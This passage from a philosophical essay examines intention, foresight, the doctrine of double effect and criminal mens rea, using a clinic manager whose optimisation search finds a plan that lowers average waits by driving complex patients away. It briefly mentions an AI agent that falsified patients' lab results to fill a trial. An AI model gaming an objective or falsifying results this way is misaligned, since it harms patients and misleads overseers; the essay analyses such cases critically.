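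Marušić and Schwenkler's reply gives the right result for both gardeners, but it relies on the difference between a means and a mere effect, which is much of what a theory of intention has to explain. Duff's test of failure offers one explanation. If the water were harmless, the murderous gardener's plan would fail, but the paid gardener's would not. A belief theorist can use this test too, but it concerns what the gardeners are trying to achieve as well as what they believe.

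### Knowledge and risk in criminal law

Criminal courts have to draw these lines in practice, because serious offences often require a particular state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, uses four levels. For the results of a person's conduct, they are:

| Level | The person's state of mind | A manager who ... |
|---|---|---|
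| Purpose | Has the conscious object of causing the result | approves plan B in order to drive the complex cases away |
| Knowledge | Is aware that the result is practically certain | does not want complaints but is sure they will come |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | suspects that the search may drive patients away and starts it anyway |
| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but is not | never thinks of the risk, though a reasonable person would |

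Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from the conduct or care the law expects. Knowledge corresponds to oblique intention in the narrower, modern sense. Under the Code, killing someone either purposely or knowingly is murder, so for that offence it usually doesn't matter whether the killer aimed at the death or was only practically certain of it.

English law has no such separate level for murder, which requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. Judges have disagreed about whether foresight is enough. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge imagined a man who escapes pursuit by boarding a plane he knows is bound for Manchester, the last place he wants to go. Lord Bridge thought the man clearly intends to travel there. Duff disagrees, provided the man would have boarded any plane, because his escape would not have failed if the plane had landed at Luton instead.

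The leading case is now *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not argue that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. When a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, a jury may not find intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

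The direction sets out when a jury is barred from finding intention, but not when it must find it. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated foresight of virtual certainty as evidence from which a jury may find intention, rather than as its definition. Two juries could therefore agree about what a defendant foresaw and still reach different verdicts.

*Woollin* excludes outcomes that a defendant thought merely probable, though Bentham and Sidgwick would have included them. Duff, writing before the case, saw arguments on both sides. A person who thinks harm is more likely than not can hardly call it bad luck when the harm occurs. But the same person might have stopped if they had been certain, which suggests they were willing to risk people's lives but not to kill. In Duff's view, someone who thinks harm possible but expects on balance that it will not happen is at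 worst reckless.

### A thousand runs

Repeated use makes it harder to say how certain a person was. Suppose that a company owns 1,000 clinics, and its director has the search find and carry out a plan for each of them. From long experience, the director knows that any one run has a 1% chance of producing a plan like B. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004%. The chance of at least one such plan is therefore:

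1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The director should expect about ten such plans, even though the odds against such a plan at any given clinic are 99 to 1. The chance that at least one clinic will be affected passes 50% at 69 runs and 99% at 459.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same system and objective. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10% chance that the system exploits the average in one run out of ten, and a 90% chance that it never does. The risk in a single run is still 1%, but the risk of at least one harmful plan in 1,000 runs is only about 10%. If the director avoids finding out which is true, wilful ignorance becomes a separate problem.

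Assume that the runs are independent and that patients leave the 412th clinic. The director cannot deny having foreseen any harm merely because nobody could have known where it would happen. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowd foresees killing people without knowing which ones. A surgeon who performs 1,000 operations, each with a 1% risk of death, can also be almost certain that some patients will die, but it would be strange to say that the surgeon knowingly killed each one who did. The patients agreed to the operations and stood to benefit, which helps to explain why we don't blame the surgeon. The cases also differ because a single throw of the grenade makes deaths nearly certain, whereas the surgeon's near-certainty comes from many separate decisions.

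The director could start all the runs with one command or approve them clinic by clinic. It would be odd if this choice alone decided what the director foresaw. The director is better described as foreseeing that patients will leave some clinics, but not that they will leave the 412th. For that clinic, the director knows only that there is a small risk that they will leave.

For Bentham, an outcome is obliquely intentional only if it seems likely to follow from "the act". Harm somewhere is likely if the act is starting the whole programme, but harm at the 412th clinic is unlikely however we count the acts. Sidgwick writes that moral judgement concerns the choice to bring about effects as the person foresaw them. By that standard, the director intends that some patients be driven away, but does not intend this for the 412th clinic's patients in particular.

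If 99% confidence is enough for belief, the director believes of each clinic that it will be unharmed, but also believes that some clinic will be harmed. These beliefs cannot all be true, a problem known as the lottery paradox. Chisholm's principle therefore yields no intention that includes harm when applied to each clinic separately, but it yields an intention to shorten waits and drive some patients away when applied to the whole programme.

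On Bratman's view, the director need not intend the harm under either description. If all 1,000 runs found harmless plans, the programme would succeed completely, and the director would have no reason to look for a way to drive patients out. Marušić and Schwenkler would presumably agree, because the director's belief rests on a known failure rate, not on any reason for wanting failures. On Peet's view, the director may intend harm at some clinics rather than cancel the programme. If the director could have paid for a review of every plan but refused, they may also intend harm at some clinics rather than pay for the review.

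Duff's remarks about luck suggest a similar division. The director cannot call it bad luck that some clinics lost patients, but the 412th clinic was unlucky to be one of them.

The legal tests also leave open whether the 1,000 runs count together. The Model Penal Code test is whether the person's conduct was practically certain to cause a result of the relevant kind, and *Woollin* refers to the defendant's actions. The American Law Institute has addressed the problem for civil claims, where US law treats harm as intended if the person knows it is substantially certain. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit that rule to cases where the person knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a limited area. Under this limit, the director could know that about ten of the 1,000 clinics would drive patients away without intending that harm, but a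 manager who was equally sure of the same harm at one clinic would intend it.

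## The doctrine of double effect

Criminal law uses the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it mainly to grade offences. In ethics, the doctrine of double effect uses a similar difference to decide whether a person may act at all. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

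### From self-defence to four conditions

Philosophers usually credit the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Augustine had condemned killing in self-defence because he thought it came from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended, while the other is beside the intention". People who fight off an attacker may intend only to save their own lives, even if the attacker dies. But defenders who use more force than necessary act wrongly, even if their intention is good.

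In 1949, Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that many later writers quote. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the good effect does not come about by means of the bad one; and
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

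Michael Walzer later argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also try to minimise it, even if that means accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine absolutely prohibit killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions may hold only that a harm needs a stronger justification when it is a means than when it is a side effect.

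Bratman's two bombers are the standard illustration, although many writers call his Strategic Bomber the tactical bomber. The contrast has a historical basis. Di Nucci notes in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that British orders in June 1940 required bomber crews to identify and aim at specific targets, but by November the orders were to aim at the centre of a city. Writers were already discussing this change in terms of double effect during the war.

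In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) describes two pilots whose outward behaviour is identical. Each bombs a military facility and destroys the children's hospital beside it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber attacks it only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital and so frighten the enemy government into surrendering. The same children die in both cases, but the doctrine permits only the tactical bomber to act.

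The manager who reads plan B and approves it foresees the complaints but does not intend them, and in this respect resembles the tactical bomber. Lengthening a form is morally neutral, but the manager resembles the terror bomber in intending the complex cases to leave, because their departure is the means of lowering the average.

### A foreseen harm still needs a justification

The doctrine requires a proportionate reason for causing a harm, even one that is foreseen but not intended, though people sometimes take it to permit any such harm. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend the treatment by calling the death a side effect, because there would be no proportionate reason for it and safer treatments exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the tactical bomber. International humanitarian law requires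 armies to take precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians, but the philosophers' example never mentions a warning.

Plan B fails the proportionality requirement even if we ignore the manager's intentions. Compared with the present arrangements, it saves 80 people two minutes each and leaves 20 people unseen. Plan A is better for every patient, since people with routine complaints wait 16 minutes instead of 18, and the complex cases see a doctor. Plan B has a lower average wait only because the average excludes the patients who are never seen. Its only advantage over plan A is that the nurses keep their free evenings.

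The doctrine also doesn't imply that causing harm as a means is always wrong. A surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life, and a dentist may probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. In these cases the person harmed is also the one who benefits.

People also cannot make a harm unintended by describing it differently to themselves. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes Anscombe's attack on the idea that you can direct your intention by making "a little speech to yourself". A bomber who drops bombs in order to kill civilians intends their deaths, even if he tells himself otherwise.

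### Untreated, or only gone from the queue

The problem is harder when a narrow description of someone's intention seems accurate. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the war ends. If they hid in deep shelters and the enemy government believed they had died, the plan would work just as well. On this view, even the terror bomber does not intend any deaths. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that under such a narrow view of means the doctrine would prohibit almost nothing, because a plan hardly ever strictly requires harming someone.

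Philippa Foot had raised the same difficulty with a story about explorers in a flooding cave. A fat man is stuck in the exit, and the explorers can escape only by blowing him out with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot suggested that anything very close to what a person aims at counts as part of the aim, but admitted it is hard to say how close it must be. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

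The problem also arises at the clinic. The manager who approves plan B needs the patients with complex cases to leave the queue, but does not need them to go untreated. If all 20 found a better doctor elsewhere, the average would still fall to 18 minutes, so the manager could sincerely hope that they do. By Duff's test of failure, the manager therefore intends their departure but not the lack of treatment that makes it harmful.

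Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies to Bennett that the terror bomber's killing is a means, because the bomber could have tried to create the appearance of death with holograms but chose to do it by killing people. This argument doesn't show that leaving the patients untreated is a means in plan B, where they go untreated because they have left. Leaving them untreated is not how the manager gets them to leave.

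Plan B is more like a case that Delaney takes from Mark Johnston. An enemy hidden in a fortress will surrender if a screen shows nuclear detonations over civilian areas. The screen shows only the detonations, so the deaths don't help bring about the surrender. Delaney answers that a rational person cannot intend to detonate a nuclear weapon over people without also intending to kill them, because the two are too closely linked. He concedes that nobody has given a precise standard for this closeness.

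For plan B, the answer presumably depends on the circumstances. If the clinic is the only one in the district, leaving the queue is very close to going untreated, but it is less close if there are three others nearby. However, if "close" means only that the harm is nearly certain to follow, the tactical bomber also intends the deaths, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes between the bombers.

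McMahan adds that closeness may prohibit too much. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker, not to kill him. But stopping him with a flame-thrower is about as close to killing him as bombing civilians is to killing them.

Delaney objects to "backsolving", or deciding first whether an act is wrong and then calling the harm a means or a side effect to match, because it makes the doctrine circular. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people's moral judgements influence what they call intentional, which would make this circularity hard to avoid.

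### Involving people in a plan

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) tried to avoid the problem by asking what a person intends for the victims, whether or not that is itself a harm. In harmful direct agency, the person deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the person's purpose, and that involvement contributes to their being harmed. In harmful indirect agency, the person intends no such involvement, or the involvement does not contribute to the harm. Quinn thought direct agency needs a stronger justification because it presumes that the victims are available for the person's purposes.

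The terror bomber intends the explosion to hit the civilians, and it kills them. It doesn't matter whether the plan strictly requires them to die. Similarly, the manager intends 20 people to give up on the form, and they go untreated because they give up. Approving plan B is therefore harmful direct agency, even if the manager hopes the 20 people find another doctor.

Quinn also distinguished between exploiting people and removing them as obstacles. The terror bomber exploits the civilians, because the plan would not work if nobody lived in the city. Plan B removes an obstacle, because the manager would do just as well if the complex cases had never existed. Quinn considered exploitation harder to justify than removal, and removal worse than harming people as a side effect. The agent that falsified patients' laboratory results to fill a clinical trial was closer to exploitation, because it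 needed those patients to reach its target.

This solution seems to cover some acts that are not especially objectionable, such as summoning someone for jury duty, which deliberately involves them in a trial and restricts their freedom. In another of McMahan's cases, someone asks a wealthy uncle to roll up the car windows in a storm, and lightning kills the uncle, although the chance was one in a million. This too seems to satisfy Quinn's definition.

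Quinn proposed to count only acts that would violate a right whatever the person's intentions. That excludes jury duty and the unlucky errand, but McMahan objects that it also excludes a nephew who makes the same request hoping that lightning will strike, so that he can inherit, because asking someone to close a car window violates no right. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe a case that the restriction does not exclude. Jack lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse to get him out of the library, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam's leaving served Jack's purpose, but Jack had no idea that Sam would die.

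McMahan's own version takes into account what the person believes. It applies when someone intends to affect another person in a way that is harmful, or that they believe will bring significant harm or a high probability of it. The objection then applies to the hopeful nephew but not to Jack. McMahan adds that some facts cancel the usual objection, including the victim's consent, guilt or duty to take part. This matters at the clinic because plan A also deliberately involves people to their disadvantage, by taking the nurses' evenings. If the nurses agreed to the new shift, their consent answers the objection, but the 20 patients did not consent to anything.

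Even so, Quinn's approach gives up some of the doctrine's traditional results. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade deliberately involves his own body in the explosion, so his death no longer counts as a mere side effect, and defenders need another explanation of why he acts well. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also argues that people can do permissible things for the same reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If those reasons made an action wrong, some actions the doctrine should allow would be wrong too.

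### Acting because a harm will occur

Frances Kamm argues that a person can rely on an effect without intending it. *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) explains her view with an example about a party. The hosts want to have fun but expect a big mess, and would not hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They also expect their guests to feel indebted and help. The hosts hold the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect adds this relation to the two in the doctrine of double effect, intending and merely foreseeing.

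Kamm uses it to explain a puzzle about runaway trolleys. Many people think it is permissible to divert a trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them anyway unless it hits the one person and stops. She thought that an extra bit of track could not make a moral difference, although the collision now seems to be a means of saving the five. Kamm answers that a bystander may divert the trolley because it will hit the one person, without aiming at the collision.

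McMahan doesn't share Thomson's intuition. He asks what the bystander should do if, after throwing the switch, she finds that she can free the one person. In the ordinary case she must free him, but in the loop case she needs his body to stop the trolley, and refusing to free him looks much like pushing him onto the track. This is a strong objection, because someone who merely relied on the collision should have no reason to prevent his escape.

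A manager could be in the position of Kamm's hosts. Suppose the manager wants a longer form because it will give doctors better notes. The form would slow down reception too much to be worth introducing, except that some patients will give up, which will keep the queue short. The manager introduces the form because people will leave, but in order to get better notes. Plan B has no other benefit that the departures could protect, and the manager approves it so that the complex cases will leave.

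Kamm's examples show that Mangan's conditions on intention and means can give different answers, because an effect may help to produce the good result without the person aiming at it. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, she also challenges the prohibition itself by considering cases in which terror-bombing even noncombatants would be permissible.

### Whether intention matters at all

Thomson's more general objection is that intentions have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb the facility beside the hospital. She argues that it would be very odd to tell him to examine what his intention would be. The reasons for and against the bombing are the value of the target and the lives of the children, rather than his intention.

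Thomson also imagines Alfred, who wants to kill his dying wife and buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. She thinks it is plainly permissible for him to give it to his wife. Her opponents seem committed to saying that he must not, and that his wife must therefore die.

T. M. Scanlon adds that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. Permissibility concerns the options a person can choose between, so it cannot depend on the reason they act on. On his view, a bad intention shows what was wrong with someone's deliberation, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

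McMahan replies that the terror bomber already has a reason for dropping the bombs and may want to know whether acting on it is permissible. Everyone can agree that frightening a government is not an acceptable reason for killing children. Whether Alfred's act is permissible depends on whether "permissible" means permissible given the facts, the evidence or his beliefs. An observer who knows about the cure may encourage Alfred to go ahead and still hold that he would be wrong to act on his plan.

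McMahan argues against Scanlon by describing someone who could save a stranger with trivial sacrifice, and whose only reason to do so is the stranger's need. This person does not see that need as a reason. If permissibility covered only what people can choose given the reasons they see, this person would be permitted to let the stranger die. It is more plausible that they should have thought harder and recognised the reason. People can deliberate about which reasons are acceptable, so it is not unfair to expect them to act on acceptable ones.

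Kamm objects that the children suffer nothing from the terror bomber that they would not also suffer from the tactical bomber. McMahan answers that this argument would also undermine the difference between killing and letting die, which Kamm and Thomson both accept. If an enemy is about to murder a man, and you could save him only by breaking several of your own bones, you are allowed not to save him. But you may not shoot him yourself at the moment the enemy would have killed him to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would be no worse off.

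Critics also have to explain what is wrong with terror bombing if intention is irrelevant. Scanlon answers that killing civilians can be permissible when the act brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons. McMahan points out that a military advantage is valuable only because it helps to win a just war, and terror might help to win it too. Di Nucci argues that if the terror bomber and the tactical bomber have the same beliefs about what would weaken the enemy, the terror bomber has chosen to pursue victory by killing children when he believed that destroying munitions would work as well. That choice is wrong whether or not the doctrine is true. If their beliefs differ, the tactical bomber might have done the same in the terror bomber's place.

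Thomson's objection is persuasive as advice to someone deciding what to do, since people who want to act well should look at the options, but it does not refute the whole doctrine. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, agrees that intentions are irrelevant and proposes looking instead at how the benefits come about. On his reading, a benefit to some people counts less in favour of an act, or not at all, if it comes at the expense of others. The manager can apply this without examining their own intentions. The 80 patients with routine complaints gain two minutes each because 20 others have left, so that gain does little or nothing to justify plan B.

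### Giving the doctrine to a machine

If the doctrine is partly about the structure of plans, a computer might be able to apply it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, built a program to do so. Earlier researchers had written versions as logic programs, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a richer language, with separate symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their program approves an action only if it can establish four things:

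- The action is not forbidden.
- The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They tested it on two trolley cases, each with two people in danger and one who could die in their place. The program approved diverting the trolley onto that person's track but rejected pushing him in front of it, only because his death would then be a means of saving the two. A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, required reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances, and they left it for later work. The program also could not handle uncertainty.

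To identify a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the person on the track, nothing stops the trolley, so the program classes his death as a means. But the test would probably fail at the clinic. If we delete every statement about the 20 patients with complex cases, the remaining 80 still wait 18 minutes, so the departure of the 20 looks like a side effect. Deleting them from the description changes the average just as driving them away would. This kind of test can detect a plan that exploits people but may miss one that gets rid of them. The clinic needs a test that keeps the 20 patients in the description and checks what happens if they come anyway.

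The program also needs information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine, although the cars behave identically. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify that a system complies if its intentions are hidden, and that the value a system places on outcomes does not always show what it intends. For a simple planning program, they treat the goal its user supplies as what the program intends. This does not establish whether the user intends the steps toward that goal.

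It is also uncertain whether a machine should follow the same principles as a person. Philosophers use the term "autonomised harming" for cases where an algorithm decides whether to harm someone, and whom. Some human permissions seem to depend on facts about humans. A driver need not sacrifice their own life to save five strangers, but a government might reasonably require self-driving cars to weigh everyone's safety equally. Fear or ignorance may partly excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person, whereas a weapon has nothing to be excused for. These are reasons to hold machines to stricter rules in some settings.

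They do not show that the difference between means and side effects disappears. The patients who leave the clinic have the same complaint about plan B whether a person or a program devised it. If a program devised it, it is harder to say who wronged them, since a program that cannot understand a duty can hardly violate one. Holding a person accountable for the harm would not settle which rules the program should have followed.

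### When nobody holds the whole plan

Mangan's conditions describe a person who foresees both effects of an action. According to a history of the doctrine in Health Care Ethics USA, a journal of Catholic medical ethics, the moral obligation behind it presumes adequate knowledge and free choice. The manager in the original story lacked that knowledge and learned how plan B worked only after the new form was in use.

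It is then unclear whether the manager meets the condition on means. If the condition concerns only causation, the manager fails it, because the average fell as a result of the complex cases leaving. But this reading would also condemn people for accidents. Suppose the manager had chosen plan A, and a builder's skip had blocked the ramp on the first day, so that the complex cases could not get in and the average fell. A harm would have produced the good result, but the manager would not have used anyone.

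If the condition concerns what the person intends as a means, the manager, who never thought of the departure, seems to pass it. But then a manager would violate the doctrine by approving plan B after reading it, but not by approving it unread. It would be strange if people could avoid a serious moral prohibition by not reading what they approve.

The revised versions don't resolve this. Fischer and colleagues point out that Quinn's definition does not require the person to foresee the harm. It could therefore apply to a manager who deliberately involves patients in a new system without knowing what the system will do to them, but for the same reason it applies to Jack. McMahan's version requires a belief that the intended effect will be harmful, which this manager did not have. *Plans and their Accomplishment* leaves open whether there are ways of intending something other than as an end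 or a means. If adopting whatever plan the search finds is one of them, the manager may have intended the departure, but a theory of intention has to establish that, and the doctrine assumes such a theory.

In a closer parallel discussed by McMahan, a commander has correctly judged that destroying a military facility justifies the loss of the hospital beside it. The only competent pilot available would carry out the mission in order to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander is permitted to send him, because commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do, while subordinates are responsible for their own intentions.

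The same defence does not work for a manager who attributes any wrongful means to the search. The commander knew what the pilot would destroy and had already weighed it against the value of the target. Nobody had weighed the departure of the 20 patients against anything, because the search compared only averages and the manager never saw the plan. Delegating the choice of means can separate the commander from the pilot's motives, but the commander is still responsible for judging the harm.

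Nye gives another reason to doubt that delegation makes much difference. He imagines someone who keeps quiet while another person pushes a man in front of a trolley to save five people. If it is wrong to push the man, Nye argues, it is also wrong to let this happen for the sake of the five, and no better if a robot does the pushing. Because the bystander sees the robot coming, the example applies directly to a manager who reads plan B and lets it run, but not to one who has no idea what the search will find.

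The requirements of proportionality and minimisation are more useful here because a manager can apply them before any plan exists. Setting an objective and starting a search is itself an act that carries risks. The manager can ask what kinds of plan would lower the average, how much harm the worst of them might do, and whether a faster clinic is worth that risk. Traditional accounts of proportionality already consider how certain a bad effect is and how much it depends on the act, so they can be extended from expected harms to mere risks of harm.

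Minimising harm would then mean choosing a safer objective or checking the result. Counting each patient who gave up as a 60-minute wait would have been enough to make the search select plan A. The manager could also have excluded plans that reduced the number of patients seen, or read the winning plan before adopting it. Walzer expects soldiers to accept greater danger to themselves to spare civilians, and an hour spent reading a plan is a small burden by comparison.

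Critics of the doctrine such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre would say that proportionality is vague, and that these judgements rest mostly on principles about how much risk a clinic may impose on its patients rather than on double effect. This seems right about the choice of objective. A manager who chose the objective carelessly may have acted wrongly even if the search happened to find plan A, and the difference between means and side effects does not help explain why.

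## Means that the person never thought of

The manager in the original story found out how plan B worked only after it was in use. Someone who thinks that this manager still intended to drive the complex cases away could argue as follows:

1. The manager intends the clinic to have the lowest possible average wait.
2. The manager intends to reach that average by whatever plan the search finds.
3. The plan that the search finds is to drive the complex cases away.
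4. Therefore, the manager intends to drive the complex cases away.

The premises look true. People often have open-ended intentions, meaning that they intend to reach an end by whatever means turns up, without knowing which. For example, a diner might ask the waiter to bring whatever wine goes best with the fish.

But the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the wine that goes best with the fish is also the most expensive on the list. By the same reasoning, the diner intended to order the most expensive wine, which is false if the diner never looked at the prices. As with Davidson's light switch and the prowler, swapping one description for another can turn a true sentence about intention into a false one. "The plan that the search finds" and "driving the complex cases away" describe the same plan, but the manager thought of it only under the first description.

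A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let F(p) mean that the search finds plan p, and D(p) that the clinic carries it out. The manager's open-ended intention is:

Intends [for some p: F(p) and D(p)]

The conclusion requires something different:

For some p: F(p) and Intends [D(p)]

The upper line means that the manager intends some plan or other to be found and carried out. The lower line means that there is a particular plan the manager intends to carry out. The upper line can be true without the lower, just as a person can intend to marry someone one day without there being a particular person they intend to marry.

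This objection leaves open whether the manager intended the departure for some other reason. Anyone who believes the manager did has to explain how an open-ended intention comes to include the particular means the search finds.

### Plans with gaps

One explanation starts from the fact that all plans are partial, as Bratman (1987) describes, and people fill in the details as they go. A woman who intends to visit London on Friday may not have chosen a train. When she settles on the 9.15, she intends to take it as a means of getting to London. Perhaps the manager likewise intends plan B as a means, except that the search filled the gap instead of the manager.

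A person can intend something while leaving part of it to others. Audi, a philosopher of action, points out that someone can intend that their hostess receive a bottle of wine while leaving open who hands it to her. The effect of settling the open detail is what matters. When the traveller chooses the 9.15, her state of mind changes, and she sets an alarm and turns down an invitation to breakfast at nine.

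*Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* (Núñez 2019) treats an intention as a set of dispositions, such as ruling out options that would prevent the goal. When the search finds plan B, the manager acquires no such dispositions towards the departure. The informed manager had to rule out a helpline for patients who struggle with the form, but a manager who doesn't know how the plan works could decide to open one without seeing any conflict.

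A person can intend a means that something else chose. A driver may let a navigation device choose the route and still intend each turn, because the instructions reach the driver's mind in time to guide what the driver does. A passenger asleep in a self-driving car intends to get home but does not intend to go past the school, even if the car takes the same route.

A supporter of the argument might say that whoever wills the end wills the means, so perhaps the manager was committed to plan B from the start, since only plan B brings the average down to 18 minutes. White gives a reason to doubt this in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the identical square tiles of a bathroom floor by 90 degrees. If intending an end were enough to justify the means, this pointless decision would give White a reason to tear up the floor.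 People who discover what an end requires can give up the end instead of accepting the means, so a manager who learned that only plan B could reach 18 minutes might have settled for 22.4.

### Intending one of several things

We could instead read "whatever plan the search finds" as a long list: plan A, or plan B, or plan C, and so on. The manager would then intend to carry out one of the plans on the list, which includes plan B.

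Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, distinguishes two ways of intending one thing or another. In one, someone who wants one of two cookies, and doesn't care which, intends to take cookie A or cookie B. Any mechanism that moves the person's hand to one of them will do, and the person needs no further intention to take that particular cookie. If the manager's intention is like this, the search is the mechanism that picks a plan, and the manager needs no intention to carry out plan B in particular, so this reading supports the manager more than the argument.

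Ferrero's other case is a traveller who will go to either a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, but doesn't yet know which will be better. The traveller pursues both for now, perhaps by making two sets of reservations, and will drop one later. Ferrero thinks partial plans have the same structure. A person who hasn't worked out a step yet intends to take one of several possible steps, and keeps them all open.

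If the manager had been in the traveller's position, plan B would have been one of the options they were pursuing. But the manager did nothing to keep plan B open, and could hardly have done so without knowing that it was an option. No one could have the whole list in mind, either. If a plan for the clinic consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁵⁰ possible plans, which is more than a quadrillion. The manager can think about them all only under a general description, such as "whatever plan the search finds", and that raises the original problem again.

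Ferrero discusses a different account of undecided plans, by the philosopher Richard Holton. In Holton's example, you need to move a tree that fell in a storm. You could lever it with a crowbar, saw it up, drag it with a rope or call a tree company. Holton thinks you have a partial intention to do each of these, which is weaker than a full intention and need not be consistent with all your other plans. Ferrero objects that this adds an unnecessary kind of attitude and explains too little. A partial intention to use the company explains why you phone it, but not why you phone now, knowing you will be busy borrowing a saw later. Holton's account would not cover plan B in any case, because he describes people as fixing on a few of the plans that have occurred to them.

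The manager's intention may be different if the system provides a shortlist. Suppose the system explains plans A and B to the manager before working out which has the lower average, and the manager says to run whichever scores better. This manager has accepted driving the complex cases away if that works best. Ferrero holds that a conditional intention is no weaker than an unconditional one. The manager might never hear which plan won, but someone who sets a trap for whoever opens a door intends to injure that person, even if the trap-setter is abroad when it happens. It is reasonable to say that the manager conditionally intended to drive the complex cases away, and that the search determined only whether the condition held.

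English and Northern Irish courts have faced a similar question about people who help with a crime without knowing exactly what it will be. In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a member of a terrorist organisation guided a car carrying several other men to a country inn. He knew they meant to attack it, but not whether they would shoot, bomb or burn it. They used a bomb, and the House of Lords upheld his convictions. The Criminal Bar Association (2016) summarises the rule in England as requiring that a helper intend to assist either a type of crime, without necessarily knowing the details, or one of a limited range of crimes that the helper had in mind.

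*R v Gilmour* (2000) shows a limit to this range. A man went along with a fire bombing that he did not think would cause serious injury. His accomplices used much more accelerant than he expected, and three people died. The court held him guilty of manslaughter but not murder, because an accessory is guilty only to the extent of his own intention.

Maxwell knew about the attack, though not about the bomb, and any attack on an inn is likely to hurt people. The manager's description, "whatever plan has the lowest average wait", includes no such harm. The comparison is imperfect because Maxwell was helping people who already had a criminal purpose. But it suggests that an open-ended intention can include a harm whose details the person doesn't know, provided they have that general kind of harm in mind.

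### What the manager's decision settled

A simpler defence of the manager is that nobody can intend what someone or something else does. If this were right, no principal would intend anything an AI system did for them, however clearly they had asked for it.

Núñez argues against this defence with the example of a general who orders troops to march south the next day and is certain they will obey. By the afternoon, the general has nothing left to do, yet still intends the troops to march south. It would be irrational, for instance, to plan to cut their provisions if this would prevent the march. People can also intend things they don't think they control. Núñez intends to meet friends for beer on Friday, although the friends may decide not to come.

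The philosopher David Velleman defends a more plausible limit on what a person can intend. He argues that an intention resolves a question that is "up to you", so a person can intend something only if intending it settles whether it will happen. Núñez thinks this is too strong and accepts only the weaker claim that people who intend something have settled in their own minds whether to pursue it.

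Even the weaker version supports the manager, because the manager had decided to run the search and to pursue the lowest average but had never considered whether to drive the complex cases away. The same would be true if the manager had given the task to an obedient committee, so the point doesn't depend on a lack of control.

### Limits that nobody states

People who say "whatever plan you find" rarely mean it literally. Someone who asks a friend to get concert tickets "however you can" is not asking the friend to rob the box office. The argument's second premise may therefore be false, because the manager may have intended to reach the lowest average by whatever *acceptable* plan the search found.

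These limits come partly from the person's other intentions. The manager presumably intends the clinic to treat people who need a doctor, and plan B conflicts with that. A manager who thought of plan B alone would notice the conflict and drop it. A search applies only the limits someone built into it or its instructions, so it can return a plan that the manager was never willing to adopt. In that case, plan B does not fit even the general description of the means that the manager intended.

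*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clear boundaries and clarity of intent in its definition of intelligent delegation. It distinguishes this from contracting with fully autonomous agents, which can pursue any number of sub-goals without checks or permission. Principals would have to trust such agents with moral decisions, and the paper suggests we may never choose to do that.

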